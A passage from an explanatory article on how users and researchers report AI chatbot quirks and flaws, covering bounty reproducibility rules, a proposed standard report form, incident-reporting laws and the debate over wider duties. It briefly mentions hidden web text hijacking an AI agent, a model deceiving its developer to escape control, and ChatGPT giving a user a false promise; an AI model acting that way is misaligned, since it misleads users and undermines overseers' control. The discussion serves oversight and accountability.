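A quirk may appear only occasionally, whereas a typical security flaw works every time an attacker follows the steps. An employee who tries the quirk's trigger a few times may therefore close the report as impossible to reproduce, even though both the user and the employee accurately described what they saw.

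OpenAI's safety bounty accounts for randomness by setting a minimum success rate. If hidden text on a web page can hijack an AI agent, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. But a short test can easily give the wrong result. If the company made ten attempts and required five successes, a flaw with a true success rate of 55% would fail the test about 26% of the time, while one with a true rate of 45% would pass about half the time.

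Even a frequent quirk can be hard to reproduce because it may depend on saved memory, a system prompt or the servers that handled the request. Microsoft partly solves this by asking researchers for a conversation ID, which they can get by typing a short command. Engineers can use the ID to look up the conversation, although privacy rules may limit what they can read.

A quirk can also appear in several companies' chatbots at once, as the seahorse did. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a shared security flaw to report it to each company separately. Security researchers can use coordination centres and public identification numbers for shared flaws, but OpenAI's policy on assigning those numbers excludes model behaviour. OpenAI also generally doesn't assign them to problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs.

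*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system to address these difficulties. People who find a flaw would fill in a standard report that includes the version, the circumstances, and estimates of how severe and how common the flaw is. Companies would accept reports of a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A central body would pass each report to every company and public authority it concerned.

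A report of the three-dash quirk along these lines might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and route | Claude Opus 5, through Anthropic's developer interface, July 2026 |
| Input | Three dashes, with no system prompt |
| Expected reply | A question about what the user meant |
| Actual reply | A story, report or other document |
| Frequency | 7 to 10 of 12 attempts |
| Comparison | 0 of 24 with a prompt describing a chat |
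| Possibly also affected | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |

An engineer could begin work from this without asking questions, and could tell that one normal reply did not disprove it. But few ordinary users would run 36 trials, so the form suits researchers better than someone who has just had a frightening conversation. A central body would also need money and staff to decide which reports deserved attention. Even then, it could only pass reports on unless companies agreed to answer them or the law required them to.

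### What the law requires

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines:

| Rules | What counts | Deadline |
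|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Closely similar incidents | 72 hours |
| AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |

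SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A seahorse loop, a miscounted letter and ChatGPT's false promise to Brooks all fall far below this threshold. The promise was deceptive, but the California rule on deception concerns a model that misleads its own developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

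The European code's definition is broader because it counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health. Gibberish, goblins and invented stories still would not qualify, but a case like Brooks's could if it happened in the EU today and the company found that its model had led to the harm.

Companies owe these duties to the government, so the duties don't entitle the person who noticed the problem to an answer. California lets the public report critical incidents to the state, but only incidents that meet the same high standard. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form takes documentation requests and copyright complaints, but has no option for reporting odd behaviour.

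European data-protection law comes closest to requiring an answer. If a chatbot makes a false claim about a person, that person can ask the company to correct or delete the data, and the company must normally respond within a month. This could help someone in Brian Hood's position if the law covered them, but not a user whose chatbot writes the wrong emoji.

### Should companies have to do more?

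The best argument for a wider duty is that a harmless-looking reply can have a serious cause. Stray Thai characters in Claude's English replies came from a fault that also put errors into people's code. A company that ignores complaints about odd but seemingly trivial replies may miss the earliest sign of a serious fault.

Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose what the public learns. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Requiring companies to publish confirmed faults would reduce this bias and help other companies check their models for the same faults.

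The main argument against requiring companies to answer is cost. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in 10,000 sent a report each week and each report took ten minutes, OpenAI would need more than 330 full-time employees just to read and answer them. Adler acknowledges that this would be expensive and that many support workers are not equipped to deal with people in crisis.

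Many reports would also be wrong, repeated or generated by AI. Security programmes already have this problem. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely used software, paused new submissions in 2026 after an influx of AI-assisted reports, according to SecurityWeek. If regulators received every odd reply as an incident, they could easily overlook the few that mattered. If companies had to answer everyone, they might send more generic emails like those Brooks received, since those would meet the requirement.

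These objections are strong against a duty to investigate every complaint, but much weaker against a public list of confirmed quirks. Thousands of reports about the seahorse describe the same problem, and one entry listing the affected models and the status of the fix would answer them all. Companies could leave out triggers that help attackers. They would still have to decide when a quirk is common enough to list, but they already publish similar notices about outages.

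A person needs to read reports of serious harm, and software could help find them among the other reports. Adler recommends the cheapest reform, which is to give the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly. A chatbot that could not forward a complaint would then be more likely to say so and direct the user to a form that reaches the company.
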